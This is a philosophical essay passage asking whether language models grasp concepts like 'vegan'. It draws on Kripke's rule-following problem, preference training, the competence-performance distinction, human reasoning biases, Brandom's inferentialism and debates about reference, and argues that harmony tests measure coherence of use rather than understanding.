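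None of these replies justifies concluding from one failed test that a model lacks the concept. Peter's understanding is credible because of everything else he does with the word. If a model correctly sorts ingredients, rules out honey and notices the butter in a recipe, its mistake about calories looks like a false belief about vegan food. If it also got the simplest cases wrong, we would have little reason to think it had the concept.

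### What makes an output an error?

Brandom's reply assumes there is a fact about which rule binds the speaker. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work an argument that no fact about an individual settles this. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what fact makes 125 correct and 5 a mistake.

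How a person is disposed to answer doesn't determine which rule they are following. People are disposed to make mistakes with long sums, so if their dispositions defined the rule, those mistakes would be correct answers under some rule other than addition. Dispositions are also finite, while addition covers numbers too large for anyone to consider.

The problem is more pressing for a model trained only to predict text. In the earlier example, the model gave "low in calories" a probability of 0.35 after "so the cake is vegan" and 0.15 without those words. These figures are incoherent as a view about cakes. But writers who use the word "vegan" may well mention calories more often than writers who just list ingredients. If so, both figures could be accurate predictions about text, and the model would have made no mistake by the only standard used in training. The figures would also be consistent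 with each other, because they would describe how two different passages continue, and those probabilities don't have to match.

Philosophers of mind face a similar problem with internal states. A frog has neurons that respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the neurons represent whatever makes them fire, they represent "fly or bee" and are never wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains the usual remedy, which is to ask what the state is supposed to respond to, given the process that selected it. That process is evolution for a frog and training for a model.

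The standard by which the model's inference is wrong could come from the community, feedback during training, or the model's own corrections.

Kripke's own solution appeals to the community. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. For "vegan", the community is English speakers, who don't consider calories when they decide whether to apply the word. A harmony test needs only this communal standard, since its list of grounds and consequences comes from outside the model. But a model that fails the test is wrong only in the way that a thermometer is wrong when it reads three degrees too high, because we could apply our standard even to a device that follows no rules.

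Feedback brings the standard closer to the model. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt x, and a separate program, the reward model r, learns to give the preferred answer y₁ a higher score than the rejected answer y₂. Arai and Tsugawa give the quantity it minimises, averaged over many comparisons:

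−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa compare this to the social sanctions that Brandom thinks create norms. An answer that people would reject now counts as a mistake, however common it is in the original text. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that such training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world.

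The feedback has limits. A rater compares whole answers, so you can't tell from a low score whether the fault was the claim about calories or the tone. Any finite set of comparisons also fits more than one rule, which is Kripke's problem again. Raters who think vegan food is always light would reward the bad inference.

The model's own corrections might provide a standard that doesn't depend on raters. When GPT-4o identified its own failed rhyme, it had in some sense failed by its own standard. A sceptic can reply that this verdict is just another output, which could also follow a strange rule. In addition, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can give too much weight to advice against its first answer. A fair test would therefore question the model's good inferences as well as its bad ones. If the model withdraws the claim about calories but keeps "contains no butter", it has a standard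 of its own and does not just change any answer that is challenged.

### When can an error be excused?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired person may say "the keys to the cabinet is missing" without having forgotten how English verbs work. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models. A model may pass a test without having the ability being tested, because it saw similar questions in training or picked up on a superficial clue. It may also fail for a reason unrelated to that ability.

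Some failures described earlier have good explanations other than a missing concept. GPT-4o was worse than chance at applying the invented operator TARN twice, but almost perfect when it wrote out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did badly on questions beginning "Is it not correct that…?" but well on the same inferences in plainer words. But nobody has yet found such an explanation for the models that could infer nothing from "although", since neither larger size nor training in reasoning helped.

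An excuse for a model's error is unconvincing if it could be given for every error. To test one, we can name the supposed obstacle in advance, remove it, and see whether the error disappears. For example, we can let the model write out its reasoning about the cake, or reword the question, but we shouldn't add that vegan cakes often contain a lot of sugar, because that would supply the missing inference. We also need to make the same change for a concept the model handles well, to check whether the change affects all the model's answers.

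Researchers can sometimes also test an excuse by examining the model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner consider a model that chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. Researchers train a probe to detect from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe reads "plural", and shifting the activity towards "singular" makes the model choose the right verb, the error came from wrong information about the subject. If the probe reads "singular" throughout, the model apparently had the right information but failed to use it, which is closer to a slip of the tongue.

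### People fail such tests too

Some of the best-known results in the psychology of reasoning are failures with logical words. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument went like this:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
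3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Line 3 is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which would also hold if cigarettes were the only addictive things and some cigarettes were cheap and harmless. The table shows how often people accepted each type of conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

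Although people were instructed to judge the logic, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points on average, while a valid argument raised it by only 32. These figures are easier to interpret than those from Poddar and colleagues' study of language models, where a preference for answering "incorrect" could look like belief bias. Among people, believability made a large difference to both valid and invalid arguments.

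People even hesitate over the introduction rule for "or", which allows the step from A to "A or B". In traditional experiments, they accepted this step less readily than other simple valid inferences, and some psychologists concluded that it is invalid. Nicole Cruz, David Over and Mike Oaksford review this research in *The Elusive Oddity of Or-Introduction* (2017). They argue that the inference only sounds odd, because someone who knows that the train is late would not normally say that it is late or cancelled. In support of this, people readily accept the inference when the instructions ask about probabilities. An excuse for a failure should have to pass a test like this one, in which the failure largely went away once the researchers removed a suspected obstacle.

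If failing a test showed that someone lacked a concept, many adults would lack "some" and "or". They would also lack "and", since people often rate "A and B" as more likely than A. It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that most people fail. But a model's mistakes should be excused for this reason only if they have a similar cause to people's, and Mancoridis and colleagues defined potemkin understanding in terms of mistakes that people don't make.

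### Does inferentialism fit language models?

We can also ask whether a model that passed every test of harmony would have the concept. An inferentialist might be expected to say yes, since inferentialism holds that a word's meaning is only its role in inference.

Arai and Tsugawa come close to this position. They point out that nobody programs a language model with rules of logic. It learns inferences such as "it is an apple, so it is a fruit" from text, and it learns to use "if" and "not" from text too. Brandom recommends this order of explanation, with material inferences first and logic later. Arai and Tsugawa also argue that a text-only model has contact with the world only through people. If someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training text with "apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably describe apples that way. They conclude that we should explain the meaning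 of such a model's words without appealing to what the words stand for.

They acknowledge several problems with applying Brandom's theory to language models. The theory reserves concepts for rational beings, and they leave open whether models qualify. It is about whole propositions, which a model's lists of continuous numbers may not contain. It also gives assertion a special place among uses of language, but it is unclear whether anything in a model separates assertions from greetings or commands. Finally, a text-only model has no perception, so it fits a more extreme inferentialism than Brandom's, one in which experience plays no part in meaning.

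Their account of truth is the least convincing part. They propose that what counts as true or correct for a chatbot depends on agreement between the model and the people who use and train it. But everyone in a community of xenophobes might agree that Germans are cruel, and a model trained on their feedback would agree too. On this account, it is hard to see what would make them all wrong.

### Commitments and entitlements

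For Brandom, having a concept takes more than a pattern of inferences. Someone who asserts that a cake is vegan makes a commitment. They must give a reason if challenged, accept what follows from the claim, and withdraw it if the cake turns out to contain butter. Other people keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Mirco Sambrotta argues that language models have no place in this practice. In *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (2023), Sambrotta grants that computers can draw conclusions and detect contradictions, but argues that these are dispositions, while meaning depends on norms, so a language user must be answerable for what it says. Sambrotta develops the argument in *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2025), and argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) that a child who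 learns to speak is treated as responsible for its mistakes, whereas training adjusts a model's statistics. On this view, a chatbot that gives reasons and withdraws claims is only simulating assertion.

Sambrotta also rejects two compromises. The first is that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. Sambrotta replies that there is usually no clear person or organisation behind the words. This reply seems hasty, since a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about refunds (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The second compromise is that a chatbot is like a child who has partly learned to assert. Sambrotta replies that a child is beginning to respond to norms of inference, while a chatbot responds only to patterns in which words occur together.

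Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an entity makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, which fits the earlier point that its claim about calories may be a good prediction. *Asymmetric Communication* makes the strongest claim of this kind. It argues that taking on a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you and you bear the consequences, and that a model's behaviour can't show that it occupies this position, however capable it is. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could create such a position for AI systems.

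Other followers of Brandom disagree. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs among those who give and ask for reasons if it can do so itself, however complex its neural network is. Simonelli, in *Sapience Without Sentience* (2026), argues for separating conceptual understanding from conscious experience. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, note that people already credit language models with beliefs and knowledge in ordinary practice, and take this as a reason for doing so, though one that further evidence could defeat.

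Part of the disagreement is about what a sanction is. Sambrotta (2023) asks whether a system could learn from its mistakes, and training seems to allow that. Sambrotta adds that we can't punish or reward machines because they can't suffer or enjoy anything. That condition concerns feeling, and we need a separate argument that feeling matters to the meaning of "vegan". But Sambrotta is right that a record of inferences doesn't show who is responsible for them, so a harmony test could give the same result for a person who stands by their words and a system that doesn't.

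### Reference to the world

Another objection is that a model's words aren't connected to the things they describe. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because its training doesn't include the link between words and the world. A learner with only a dictionary has a similar problem, since every definition leads only to more words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack them.

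Many of the replies that Millière and Buckner survey begin with another idea of Kripke's. People can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the people who named him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of our linguistic community. But Kripke thought that each speaker must intend to use the name as the person they learned it from did. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue past usage. Jessica Pepp denies that borrowing a name requires this intention.

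New names are harder to explain. A model can draw a picture from keyboard characters and invent a name for part of the picture, which it can't have borrowed from anyone. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that we may have to credit the model with intentions if that best explains its behaviour.

Inferentialists reply more simply that meaning doesn't always depend on reference. As Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. They think its meaning comes from its connections with other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Millière and Buckner doubt whether statistical associations amount to the inferential roles the theory requires, because the associations may lack normative force. Havlík (2023) is more confident and argues in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that models genuinely understand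 language and that their words are grounded.

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) separates two questions that make these positions easier to compare. The first is whether a theory credits meaning to language models in general or only to chatbots trained on feedback. The second is whether that meaning is inferential or referential. Someone could consistently hold that a model has inferential meaning but lacks referential meaning. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* considers a model that produces "The capital of France is Paris". Whether the model has said anything depends on which theory of meaning sets the requirements, so no experiment on the model could settle the question by itself.

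### What harmony measures

Harmony has little to do with reference. A model could use the invented word "dorvan" in perfect harmony, applying it on exactly the grounds we gave and drawing exactly the consequences we listed, although nobody has ever called a real cake dorvan. Harmony doesn't guarantee truth either, since a committed xenophobe could pass the test with "Boche". Settling what the words refer to wouldn't guarantee truth, because a model can refer successfully and still say something false, as Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*.

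A model can explain its actions coherently when it is wrong about why they worked, and also when it is right about the problem but can't fix it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments from December 2025 and January 2026 that show both. Claude Opus 4.5 improved two kinds of system, explaining each change before making it, and GPT-5.2 was used as a check. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned then changed as predicted. In making compiled programs run faster, the model's changes worked more often than its explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In tuning the training of an image classifier, its explanations were correct more often than its changes worked, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. With only two tasks, which also differed in the number of available changes,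 the study can't show how common these mismatches are.

Perfect harmony wouldn't prove understanding either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table. If the table's author were careful, the machine's inferences would be in harmony for every word, though few people would say that it understood any of them. Language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount of that data. But telling the two apart takes evidence of that kind, which a harmony test doesn't provide.

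Harmony measures coherence of use, the fit between a model's reasons for applying a word and the conclusions it then draws. This matters to anyone who relies on those conclusions, whether or not the model understands them. If a model labels a cake "vegan" because of its ingredients, a diabetic customer needs to know that it won't then treat the label as evidence about the cake's sugar content.
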